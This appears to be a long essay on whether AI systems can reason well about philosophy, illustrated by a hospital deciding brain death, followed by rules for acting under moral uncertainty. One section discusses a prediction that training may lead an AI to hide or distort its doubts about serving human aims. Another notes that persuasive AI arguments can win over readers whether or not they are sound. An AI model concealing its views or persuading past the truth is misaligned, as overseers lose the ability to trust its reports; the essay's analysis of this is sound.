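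He then separates the capability to do philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to reason that way when acting. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability eventually, though people may need it earlier for work on making AI safe. He worries more about disposition. A system might know exactly where people would draw the line between persuasion and manipulation after years of thought, but draw it somewhere else when dealing with them. A philosophy examination mainly tests capability, because a system can give the answer the examiner wants and act on a different one.

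Manipulation is his main example, since a system often couldn't just ask people what counts as manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* adds that people's goals are unsettled and open to influence, which makes it hard to find a principled difference between good advice and manipulation. Suppose a committee member hasn't decided whether respect for the body matters more to her than respect for the person who has gone. Telling an AI system to serve her goals gives it little guidance, because the goals she ends up with will depend partly on how the system describes the patient.

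Carlsmith proposes that developers collect examples of people reasoning well about real decisions, train systems in related skills such as logic and forecasting, and have leading philosophers rate the results. They could also study how a system's reasoning changes in unfamiliar situations and inspect its internal workings. He concedes that ethics may be unusually hard to evaluate, because people can eventually check a political forecast against events, but agreement among philosophers on an ethical question doesn't show that they are right.

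Dai replies that Carlsmith understates the difficulties. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and there is no final authority to check it against. AI systems might therefore overtake people in most fields while still reasoning badly about philosophy, and by then it could be too late to stop. Dai doubts that human ratings would remain reliable once a far more capable system was optimising for them. Researchers are developing scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Dai finds the published results underwhelming so far and expects scalable oversight to be especially hard in philosophy. Dai also warns that a system could seem philosophically competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy.

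Dai's last objection is to the aim of human-like philosophy itself. Dai argues that philosophers disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range with its errors, or find some compromise, and Dai finds none of these acceptable. Another reader gave a small example of the problem. Carlsmith describes philosophers as typically adjusting their principles and their verdicts on cases until the two fit, a state they call reflective equilibrium. The reader warned that including this method in the definition of human-like philosophy could be a philosophical mistake, since some philosophers reject it.

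### Training that punishes doubt

Dai's warning in December 2025, that training could teach an AI system to suppress philosophical doubt, rests on this argument:

1. Nobody has established what values are, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about it.
2. On some theories that are still serious candidates, a system should sometimes put other things before human aims, such as an objective moral truth or what the system itself would value on reflection.
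3. So a competent system can't be certain that serving human aims is right.
4. Developers train systems to serve human aims reliably, so the training discourages reasoning that leads to doubt about them.
5. So the training may teach a system to avoid or distort that reasoning.

The distortion could take several forms. The system might adopt strong anti-realism, because that view makes it easiest to be sure that serving people isn't a mistake. It might say it is uncertain about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

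The fourth step is the weakest. A doctor can doubt whether morality is objective and still follow the hospital's rules, so developers could reward a system for following instructions without penalising it for expressing doubt. Dai assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does, which would give developers a reason to discourage some of them. One reply suggested having one system research philosophy without any sense of itself as having interests, while others plan for people or only follow instructions. This could weaken the pressure on the research system, but it wouldn't help a hospital that consults a general-purpose assistant trained for all these tasks.

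Dai's argument is a prediction with no experimental support, but it still gives a reason to discount an AI system's opinions on some questions more than others. The system's training bears much less on its conclusions about brain death than on its conclusions about whether AI systems should obey people or have interests of their own.

### The case for waiting for better systems

Even if current systems are poor philosophers, later ones may be much better. Bostrom's advice to leave questions to better-equipped successors depends on this. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks that even if such systems fell short, they would probably get closer than humans do.

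One of his reasons is that philosophy needs few experiments, so a large number of AI systems could work on it quickly. They could also devise better methods than people have. He relies most on a comparison with human evolution, which selected people for reproduction, not philosophy. The general reasoning ability it produced still let them work out, for instance, that some once-popular theories were false. Developers who aim directly at clear thinking should be able to do better.

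The comparison shows that philosophical knowledge doesn't require a mind built for philosophy. However, humans still divide almost evenly over many of philosophy's best-known questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that reflection may only make a reasoner's beliefs consistent, so a system with mistaken starting points could remain mistaken. He also thinks systems only somewhat better than the best philosophers probably wouldn't come to agree on the hardest questions either.

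*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, gives another argument for optimism. According to the post, Williamson thinks that philosophy is a science, no more different from the other sciences than they are from one another. If so, AI systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. Williamson also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions by thousands of people, and many copies of a system could make these contributions at the same time.

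The post's author nevertheless thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. Dai wrote in 2023 that it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for science and philosophy, since people understand the methods of science much better. One reader of the post thought people get stuck in wrong answers unusually easily in philosophy, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and experience rarely reveals mistakes.

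Running more copies of an AI system might not help. Philosophers publish more and more without converging, perhaps because they rarely build on one another's results. If so, a million AI systems trained on their work might produce many more papers with the same problem. The systems would do better if their developers could get them to rely on one another's findings, but that would first require a way to tell which findings are sound.

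The 60% covers only whether such a system is possible, so an official with a deadline also has to adjust it. Suppose she thinks that, if such a system is possible, there is a 50% chance that someone will build it before her decision is due, and a 50% chance that she could then tell it apart from one that merely sounds wise. Her chance of getting a correct answer she can recognise by waiting is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. These inputs are guesses, but 15% would be well above the rough 2% per decade suggested by the record on big philosophical questions. Waiting for AI could therefore be more likely to work than waiting for philosophers, but still be a poor plan, since it would fail about 85% of the time.

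The order in which AI systems gain abilities also matters. In its interview with Dai, Forethought asks whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. A lag would delay answers while new technology raised more philosophical questions. The ventilator alone raised the committee's question about death. If AI systems help scientists produce many such inventions in a decade while philosophy improves only slightly, officials will face more unanswered questions than they do now.

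### Systems that judge other systems

The "escalating ladder" is one of two ways Adelstein describes to train AI systems that are better philosophers than people can train directly. Human philosophers rate AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. Developers use the ratings to produce better systems, which then rate the next generation. This relies on people being able to recognise philosophy that is better than they could write themselves, as a reader can see that Parfit is a great philosopher without being one.

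In a debate published by Forethought, Adelstein defended these ideas to Fin Moorhouse, who doubted that systems could improve by evaluating one another as well as the plan requires. The requirement is demanding because errors can accumulate. If each round has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, and an error in any round carries over into all later ones, the chance that the standards are still sound after ten rounds is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a 90% chance per round, it is about 35%. Better evaluators might notice earlier mistakes, which would improve these odds, or they might just apply the mistaken standards more skilfully.

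The two also discussed whether anyone could tell that a system was better at philosophy than every human, and what would happen if people selected against conclusions that seemed weird. A panel of respectable Athenians in the fourth century BC might well have marked down an argument that all slavery was unjust. A ladder that started with their ratings could have produced increasingly sophisticated defences of slavery.

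Adelstein's other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several highly capable systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to the ones that did best.

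The contest would help if the habits that make a system good at forecasting also make it good at philosophy. It would remove systems that are careless with evidence or overconfident. But it can't compare systems on anything that doesn't affect their forecasting scores. If one system starts from the intuition that a body with a beating heart is alive, and another from the intuition that a person who can never be conscious again is dead, both may predict equally well which patients will recover. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that having the correct starting intuitions may be what matters in ethics, but sees no better way to be confident in the answers.

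Adelstein would also give weight to agreement between systems trained in different ways. How much weight it deserves depends, as with human advisers, on how independent the systems are. Suppose five systems each have a 70% chance of choosing the right one of two equally likely answers, and all five agree. If their errors are independent, the credence in their answer should be 0.7^5 ÷ (0.7^5 + 0.3^5), or about 99%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all five repeat an opinion common in their training texts, which is right 70% of the time, and that otherwise their errors are independent. The probability that they agree on the right answer is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7^5, or 0.434, and on the wrong one 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3^5, or 0.151. Their agreement then justifies a credence of about 74%, only slightly more than the 70% justified by one system's answer.

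The debate matters because Adelstein wants to hand high-stakes decisions to AI systems, which he thinks is the most likely route to a great future. He leans towards telling the systems to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to coincide in the end. He and Moorhouse also discussed whether people should be able to take control back. As long as nobody can verify a system's philosophy, a reversible handover is better because people can correct mistakes they notice, though it protects them less if the system influences what they notice.

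### Tests of current systems

Until recently, researchers had few ways to test AI systems on philosophy. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, lists Project Gutenberg among its benchmarks for philosophy, but Project Gutenberg is a library of old books and has no test questions. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, produced texts comparable to those of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, though a text that sounds like Dennett can still contain a bad argument.

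The dataset by Cooper and colleagues provides a more useful test, based on the idea that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, supporters and critics of utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the greatest total wellbeing, can agree that some objections to it are more central than others. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects including ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Human experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on its overall quality and on separate features, such as whether it attacks a central claim and whether the attack succeeds.

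One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique is that the first premise already makes a moral claim. This is wrong because someone can report what Aunt Dahlia believes without making any moral claim. A strong critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the weak critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the strong one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an AI system released in May 2025, gave the weak critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

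Cooper and colleagues regard this as a typical failure, in which a system reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. When they added worked examples to the instructions, the systems reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures. More capable systems also did better on the dataset, which somewhat supports the view that philosophical ability comes with general ability. But giving the systems extra time to reason before answering didn't usually improve their scores.

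The main score penalises a system each time it puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order. The penalty is the gap between the human rater's scores for the two critiques, so it is a full point if they were scored 1 and 0, but only 0.05 if they were scored 0.35 and 0.30. This is a sensible way to measure agreement with the rater, so the result is only as good as the rater's judgement. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the other five experts gave 512 ratings between them. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she most disagreed with the best AI systems, which may have caught her own mistakes but could also have moved her scores towards theirs.

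A system might also score well just by recognising a critique's style, because critiques written by AI systems tend to be weak and the long ones written by the researchers are nearly always strong. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used the dataset to compare systems before and after training, but its scores can't be compared with the published ones because the original instructions to the systems weren't public. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer, most answers from one system ended in the middle of its reasoning, so that test had to be repeated with a limit of 4,096.

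*ArgBench* (2026) combines 46 existing tests of skill with arguments and uses them to test five families of language models. Of the five skills covered, the models did worst at assessing the quality of arguments, which is B in Dai's model, the part that looked easiest to train. Writing out their reasoning helped the models in this study, unlike in the other one, so a committee can't assume that it will or won't help with its own question.

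*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand theories about the nature of law and apply them in legal reasoning. These skills are close to what a committee needs when it asks what a theory of death would imply for a particular patient, but a good score wouldn't show that a model could choose the right theory.

These tests cover only a few kinds of reasoning, and developers have released much stronger systems since Claude Opus 4. Bentham's Bulldog considers current systems better at philosophy than most undergraduates and worse than PhD students. That is one reader's impression, but these tests would not give a committee a much better estimate of how often a system's philosophical conclusions are true.

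### Why being convinced is weak evidence

A committee member who finds a system's argument convincing would be unwise to conclude that the system is good at philosophy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) show why in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.

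In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human debaters had chosen the ten policy stances they expected to argue best, and researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. In the last experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

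Someone's being convinced is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to be convinced had it been false. Suppose a persuader wins over 60% of listeners when its answer is true and a proportion *f* when it is false. If a committee member starts with even odds and is then won over, her credence should be

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + *f*)

If *f* is 10%, this is 86%. If *f* is 48%, the rate at which the AI systems converted opponents, it is only 56%. The experiments didn't measure *f*, since nobody had a list of which policies were right. But the systems were arguing for stances that the debaters had chosen, so they could defend a conclusion persuasively without having reached it themselves.

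The advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information the systems produce. An average AI reply was 294 words long and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI systems' advantage over humans was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

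The researchers had told these systems to persuade, and a system may behave differently when a hospital asks it for a balanced account. Philosophical arguments also rely less on facts than policy arguments do, so the advantage could be smaller. But training a system on human ratings of its arguments rewards it for convincing the raters, even if nobody tells it to persuade.

### What a user can check

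A committee can do most of the following checks in an afternoon. The last one needs the developer's help.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Have the system argue for each answer in separate conversations with different readers | Whether it can convince people of either answer | A false answer that is easier to argue for |
| Change the wording and the order of the questions | Verdicts that depend on presentation | An error that stays the same under every wording |
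| Give it arguments with flaws the committee already knows | Whether it notices bad reasoning | Flaws nobody has found, or a system that remembers the example from its training |
| Test it on questions with checkable answers | Carelessness and overconfidence | Mistaken starting intuitions about philosophy |
| Ask systems from different developers | Errors peculiar to one system | Errors they all learned from the same texts |
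| Limit the length of its answers and check each claim | False facts and gaps in the reasoning | Objections that it left out |
| Compare its answers about its own values before and after safety training | Training that suppresses doubt | Doubts that it has learned to hide |

Suppose the AI system argues to one group of readers that the patient is dead and to another that the patient is alive, and each group becomes 13 points more confident in the answer it was given. The committee has then learned how persuasive the system is, but these results don't help it decide whether the patient is dead.

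An AI system is much safer to use for work that people can check themselves. It could list the rival accounts of death, look for hidden premises in the surgeon's argument, or work out what each account implies about a patient who breathes unaided. An objection that the committee can follow and confirm is just as good whether a person or the system thought of it. The system may still miss the most important objection, so the committee should also ask people on each side what it missed.

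The AI system's own verdict on whether the patient is dead should count for very little. It learned largely from what people have written, so its errors probably correlate with those of the hospital's 20 advisers at least as much as the advisers' errors correlate with one another. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.2, the 20 advisers are equivalent to about 4.17 independent judges, and adding the system raises that to 4.20.

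## Choosing an action while the question is still open

A regulator has to decide this month whether to protect an animal raised for food. Nobody knows whether it can suffer, but after weighing the experts' opinions, she has a credence of 0.1 that it can. Protection would leave farmers and shoppers worse off by 2 units of value. Without it, the harm is 50 units if the animal can suffer and nothing if it can't.

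Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in the regulator's position. They devised most of these rules for moral uncertainty, but the rules work the same way for uncertainty about minds. The regulator may be unsure both what the animal feels and whether such simple feelings would matter morally.

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule is to act on the theory with the highest credence. The regulator is 90% sure that the animal can't suffer, so she leaves it unprotected. Under this rule, she never has to compare how much is at stake on different theories.

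However, the result depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she gives a credence of 9% to each of ten theories of consciousness that imply the animal can't suffer, and 10% to one that implies it can. The last theory is her favourite, so under the rule she should protect the animal. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the same figures for someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism but divides that credence among ten versions of it. Under the rule, this person should follow egoism, which they think is only 10% likely.

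Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would count two theories as one only if the person is certain of never facing a case where the two require different actions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that this leaves real people with very little credence in any single theory, because most theories have variants that require different actions in some rare case.

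The regulator can avoid the problem by adding up the credences behind each option and choosing the option most likely to be right. She then leaves the animal unprotected however finely she divides the theories. But this rule also ignores the stakes, so she would leave it unprotected even if the harm were 50 million units.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and his co-authors defend a rule that uses both credences and stakes. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *A* is

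EC(*A*) = Σᵢ C(*T*ᵢ) × CWᵢ(*A*)

where C(*T*ᵢ) is the person's credence in theory *T*ᵢ, and CWᵢ(*A*) is the value that theory assigns to the option. The person should choose the option with the highest total.

For the regulator, this means choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. She loses 2 units if she protects the animal and 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average if she doesn't, so she should protect it. The expected losses are equal at a credence of 2 ÷ 50, or 4%.

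The best argument for the rule is that people already handle ordinary risks this way. A driver shouldn't speed round a blind corner to save a minute, even if there is probably nobody in the road. The rule can apply to moral truths even though they aren't a matter of chance. The 1,000th decimal digit of π isn't a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

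MacAskill and colleagues also imagine Sophie, who would never eat a person but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

The rule can also lead to compromises. Suppose the regulator could require farmers to stun the animals before slaughter, which would cost 0.1 units and prevent 40 of the 50 units of harm.

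| Option | Loss if the animal can't suffer | Loss if it can | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Require stunning | 0.1 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Protect fully | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Stunning has the lowest expected loss, even though doing nothing is better if the animal can't suffer and full protection is better if it can. Someone who follows the most likely theory, or picks the option most likely to be best, would therefore never choose stunning.

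A calculation like this can mislead if it leaves out a serious theory. Some philosophers have argued that even a small credence in animals' moral importance makes eating meat wrong, because no view forbids vegetarianism. MacAskill and colleagues point out that some views do count against it. People who buy meat cause farmers to raise more animals, and on the total view in population ethics, adding animals whose lives are worth living is good. If protection raises prices and farmers keep fewer animals, the regulator may have to count that as a loss. She also has to consider what else the money could do. The book cites an estimate that a charity could save a child's life for about $3,200.

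Recent work on machine ethics uses variants of these rules. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by priority, and its system needs another method only when theories are tied. A higher-priority theory can therefore overrule a lower one, however much is at stake according to the lower one.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) uses the weighted average but lets the weights vary with the context. In one example, a robot gives a utilitarian theory a weight of 0.2 when assessing the room on the left and 0.6 for the room on the right. Those weights can't both be credences in the same theory, because utilitarianism doesn't become more likely when the robot considers another room. They can also lead the robot to choose an option that is worse than another under every theory. If the left and right rooms score 10 and 9 under the utilitarian theory, and 1 and 0 under the other theory,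 the left room is better under both. But the weighted score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 for the room on the left and 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4 for the room on the right.

### Comparing stakes across theories

If the regulator puts the harm at 10 units instead of 50, her expected loss from doing nothing falls from 5 to 1. The break-even credence rises to 20%, and full protection is no longer worth its cost. So she has to know where the figure for harm comes from.

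The number depends partly on facts, such as how many animals there are and how farmers treat them. But two officials could agree on these facts and still disagree about the number. Suppose they are comparing a theory on which the animal's suffering matters with one on which it doesn't. The first theory may imply that the harm is 25 times as bad as the cost of preventing it. But that ratio doesn't determine how bad the harm or the cost is on the first theory compared with the same cost on the second.

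| | The animal doesn't matter | It matters, version 1 | It matters, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Harm without protection | 0 | 50 | 10 |

In both versions, the harm is 25 times the cost. With version 1, the expected loss is 2 with protection and 5 without, as before. With version 2, it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.84 with protection and 1 without, so the regulator should do nothing. The ratio is high in version 1 because the animal matters more than sceptics think, and in version 2 largely because human costs matter less.

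Version 1 is the natural choice if the regulator doubts only whether the animal can suffer, because her view of how much farmers' losses matter doesn't depend on the answer. MacAskill and colleagues think the same comparison is natural when two theories differ only in which beings count, but they also think someone could reasonably give credence to both versions. If the regulator divides her 10% equally between them, the expected loss is 1.92 with protection and 3 without, so she should protect the animal.

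Some theories have no natural common scale. Utilitarians value an extra year of good life equally for everyone, while prioritarians give more weight to people who have had less. Suppose a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. Giving nine more years to a 16-year-old is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. Giving nine more years to a 64-year-old is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian. One prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second, and nothing in either theory shows which exchange rate is right.

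Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. When there are only two options, this gives every theory the same stakes, so the regulator would again follow the 90%. His proposal can also distort theories that are easy to compare. Suppose one theory counts only humans, and another values an animal's life at half a human's. A world of 100 humans should be worth 100 on both, and adding 800 animals raises the second theory's figure to 500. If the world with animals must score 100 on each theory, the second theory's value for the 100 humans falls to 20, although neither theory's supporters think humans matter less.

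To avoid favouring one theory, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling each theory's values to have the same spread (variance) across the possible options, but only when the theories can't be compared directly. This lets the regulator continue when she has no exchange rate between the theories, but if she has good reason to think one theory's stakes are higher, the method discards that information.

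### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested a method, which he was developing with Toby Ord, that avoids the need for a common scale. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and does what the parliament decides. He offered this as a metaphor and said it was underspecified.

If the delegates simply voted, the regulator's 90 sceptics would outvote the other ten. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain before they vote. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins, so a tiny minority can't win by luck.

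With stunning on the agenda, the sceptics expect a 10% chance of full protection if they make no deal, which is an expected loss of 0.2 on their theory. The other ten delegates expect a 90% chance that the animal goes unprotected, so their expected loss is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 2 = 45.2. Stunning would reduce the sceptics' loss to 0.1 and the minority's to 10.1, so all 100 delegates vote for it. Multiplying all of one side's figures by five would not change the vote, because each side compares the options using only its own figures.

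This also means that the majority won't sacrifice much for the minority's benefit. If stunning required a sacrifice of 0.3 units, the sceptics would refuse, although its expected loss of 1.3 would still be the lowest of the three options. If the only options were full protection and nothing, the parliament would have no compromise to agree on and would leave the animal unprotected.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out voting and use a version of the solution that the mathematician John Nash gave for bargaining problems. It selects the outcome that maximises

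(*v*₁ − *d*₁)^*c*₁ × (*v*₂ − *d*₂)^*c*₂ × …

where *v* is the outcome's value on a theory, *d* is what that theory would get if the bargaining failed, and *c* is the credence in the theory. They tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was better. In the published version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it an open question whether bargaining is better than a form of expected choiceworthiness that puts theories on a common scale using only the structure of their values.

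A parliament's majority preferences can also be inconsistent. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three policies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever policy the person chooses, most delegates prefer another one.

The outcome may also depend on which decisions the parliament considers together. The ten delegates who care about the animal could offer their votes on a food-labelling law in exchange for stricter protection, but only if both issues are on the agenda. If the parliament votes on each issue separately, the person could end up with a set of decisions that every theory ranks below another available set. Settling every decision of a lifetime at once would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out the result.

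### Tiny credences in enormous stakes

Newberry and Ord describe a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Suppose growing the farmed animal's feed kills 10 million insects a year, and the regulator gives this theory a credence of one in 100,000. Their deaths then count as much as 100 human deaths and could determine nearly everything the regulator does, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

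The weighted average runs into a worse problem if a theory treats some act as infinitely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is 99% sure he should lie but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is never permissible. If that theory gives lying a value of minus infinity, so does the weighted average. But Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have a value of minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them.

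Giving extreme theories a credence of zero is one remedy, but it is overconfident, because no evidence could then change one's mind about them. Respected philosophers, including Immanuel Kant on some readings, have held extreme theories that contain absolute prohibitions.

Another option is to limit how much value can be at stake. With a limit of 1,000 units on all harm to animals, no theory could imply that a billion units depended on one decision. But if past farming had already caused 990 units of harm, the regulator would count at most 10 of the next 50, so its decision about animals alive now would depend on how much harm past animals had suffered.

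She could also ignore every theory with a credence below one in 10,000. But if 200 such theories each had a credence of one in 20,000 and all predicted the same disaster, she would be ignoring a 1% chance of it.

Another remedy is to compare the theories differently. Doug assumed that both theories value a life equally, which made lying infinitely worse on the absolutist theory. He could instead assume that they agree about how bad lying is, which makes lives matter infinitely less on the absolutist theory. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less natural, but calculate that Doug should lie if his credence in it is at least about a hundredth of his credence in absolutism. This helps with absolute prohibitions but not with the insect case, where the stakes are enormous but finite.

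A parliament would give the insect theory one delegate in 100,000, so the theory could rarely change the outcome. Newberry and Ord accept that protection against such unlikely theories almost requires inconsistency. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is too reckless about small chances of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or intransitive, meaning that it can prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C.

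MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism also arises with factual uncertainty, so a solution there would probably work for moral uncertainty too. That may be right, but the regulator doesn't have the solution yet. She also can't distinguish a credence of one in 100,000 from one in 10 million, and the insects would count as 100 human deaths with the first figure but only one with the second. If a decision depends on a number she can't estimate to within a factor of 100, she shouldn't let the calculation decide it.

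### Doubts about the rule itself

The regulator may also be unsure which rule to use. She could look for a second rule for choosing the first, but she might doubt that one too, and so on without end.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that although someone could have doubts at any given level, it doesn't follow that anyone could have them at every level at once. People can understand only so many levels. They sketch a solution in which a person goes up to the first level where they have no doubt and follows the rule there. A person counts as having no doubt about a rule they have never considered, though it is hard to see how they could follow such a rule. MacAskill and colleagues admit that the sketch has gaps, and that any such theory must impose at least one rule even on people who doubt that rule.

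An official can often avoid the regress by checking whether the rules lead to different actions. The table is based on the assumptions that the regulator's 90% represents a single theory and that stunning always prevents four-fifths of the harm.

| Rule | If she can only protect fully or do nothing | If she can also require stunning |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest theory | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Option most likely to be right | Do nothing | Do nothing |
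| Expected choiceworthiness, harm of 50 | Protect fully | Require stunning |
| Expected choiceworthiness, harm of 10 | Do nothing | Require stunning |
| Parliament | Do nothing | Require stunning |

With only two options, her choice of rule could lead to a loss of up to 48 units if the animal can suffer. With stunning available, the rules differ only on whether it is worth giving up 0.1 units, so she can choose stunning without deciding which rule is correct. If the rules still differed on something important, she should choose one before calculating its result, so that she couldn't pick the rule that gave the answer she wanted.

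### When simpler practices beat calculation

Stunning is acceptable, though not ideal, on every serious view. Looking for such options is often more useful than refining the numbers. Stunning has the lowest expected loss for any credence between 0.25% and 19% if the harm is 50 units, and between about 1.3% and 95% if the harm is 10. The regulator can therefore be badly wrong about both the harm and the credence and still make the same choice.

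This practice can also make a public body's decisions easier to justify. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* connects the rules for individual uncertainty with a tradition in political philosophy about how a government can justify its laws to people who reasonably disagree. Most people who think the animal can't suffer could accept a rule that burdens them very little, but they might resent bearing the burden of full protection because of someone else's 10% credence.

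Looking for an option acceptable to everyone works best when such an option sacrifices little and the figures are mostly guesses. Calculation is better when the compromise still allows a lot of harm. If the regulator's credence rose to 30%, stunning would have an expected loss of 3.1, and she should protect the animal fully.

Reversible steps are useful when better evidence will arrive before most of the harm occurs. Suppose the costs and harms build up evenly over ten years, and a study of the animal's nervous system will produce results after two. If the only options are full protection and doing nothing, protecting the animal for those two years costs 0.4 units, whereas leaving it unprotected has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The regulator could start with protection that expires unless she renews it.

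A step that can formally be reversed may be hard to reverse in practice. Farmers who build sheds during a trial without protections will have a reason to oppose later rules, and farms that close during a trial with protections may never reopen. A later decision also cannot undo suffering that has already happened.

Proportionate precaution means taking stronger measures as the credence and the possible harm increase. An agency responsible for dozens of species could decide in advance to monitor a species when its credence is below 1%, require cheap measures between 1% and 20%, and consider full protection above 20%. Fixed thresholds work better than a fresh calculation for each animal when officials need to treat similar cases alike, or when an industry could press them to adjust the figures. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, since an animal at 19% would get much less protection than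 one at 21%. The agency would also have to depart from them when unusually many animals were at risk.

The regulator can also compensate the losing side. If she protects the animal, she can pay farmers for some of their costs. The total cost stays the same, but the public helps pay for a precaution taken on its behalf. If she leaves the animal unprotected, she can't compensate the animals, but she can spend money on something that matters on the view she didn't act on, such as better conditions for other species.

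*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a similar proposal for a donor who is torn between improving global health and helping future generations. If her credence in the first view is 60%, she gives 60% of her donations to global health. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a related model in which representatives of each theory receive resources in proportion to credence and then bargain. On this approach, the regulator could spend 10% of a discretionary budget the way people who think the animal can suffer would want. When the theories have no common scale and the budget is easy to divide, sharing money like this is easier than calculating. It doesn't help with a single choice that can't be divided, and people who think an act is absolutely forbidden won't accept payment for it.

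The hospital committee has none of these options. If its members accept that the two possible errors can be weighed against each other, they have to compare the expected losses. Let *K* be the loss from killing a living patient and *R* the loss from refusing to take organs from a dead one. Removing the organs has the lower expected loss if the credence that the patient is dead is above

*K* ÷ (*K* + *R*)

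If the staff would operate only when at least 95% sure, they are treating a wrongful killing as 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. They can discuss whether that ratio is right even if they never agree about the nature of death. At a ratio of three to one, they would need to be only 75% sure, but the panel of 20 advisers could justify a credence of no more than 67%.

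## How public bodies have decided philosophical questions on a deadline

In many countries, the law lets hospital staff treat a patient as dead once the brain has permanently stopped working. Public bodies adopted this rule without settling what death is. They have also chosen rules that officials can apply to embryos and animals, while leaving the philosophical questions open. Legislators and companies are starting to do the same for AI systems.

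### Brain death

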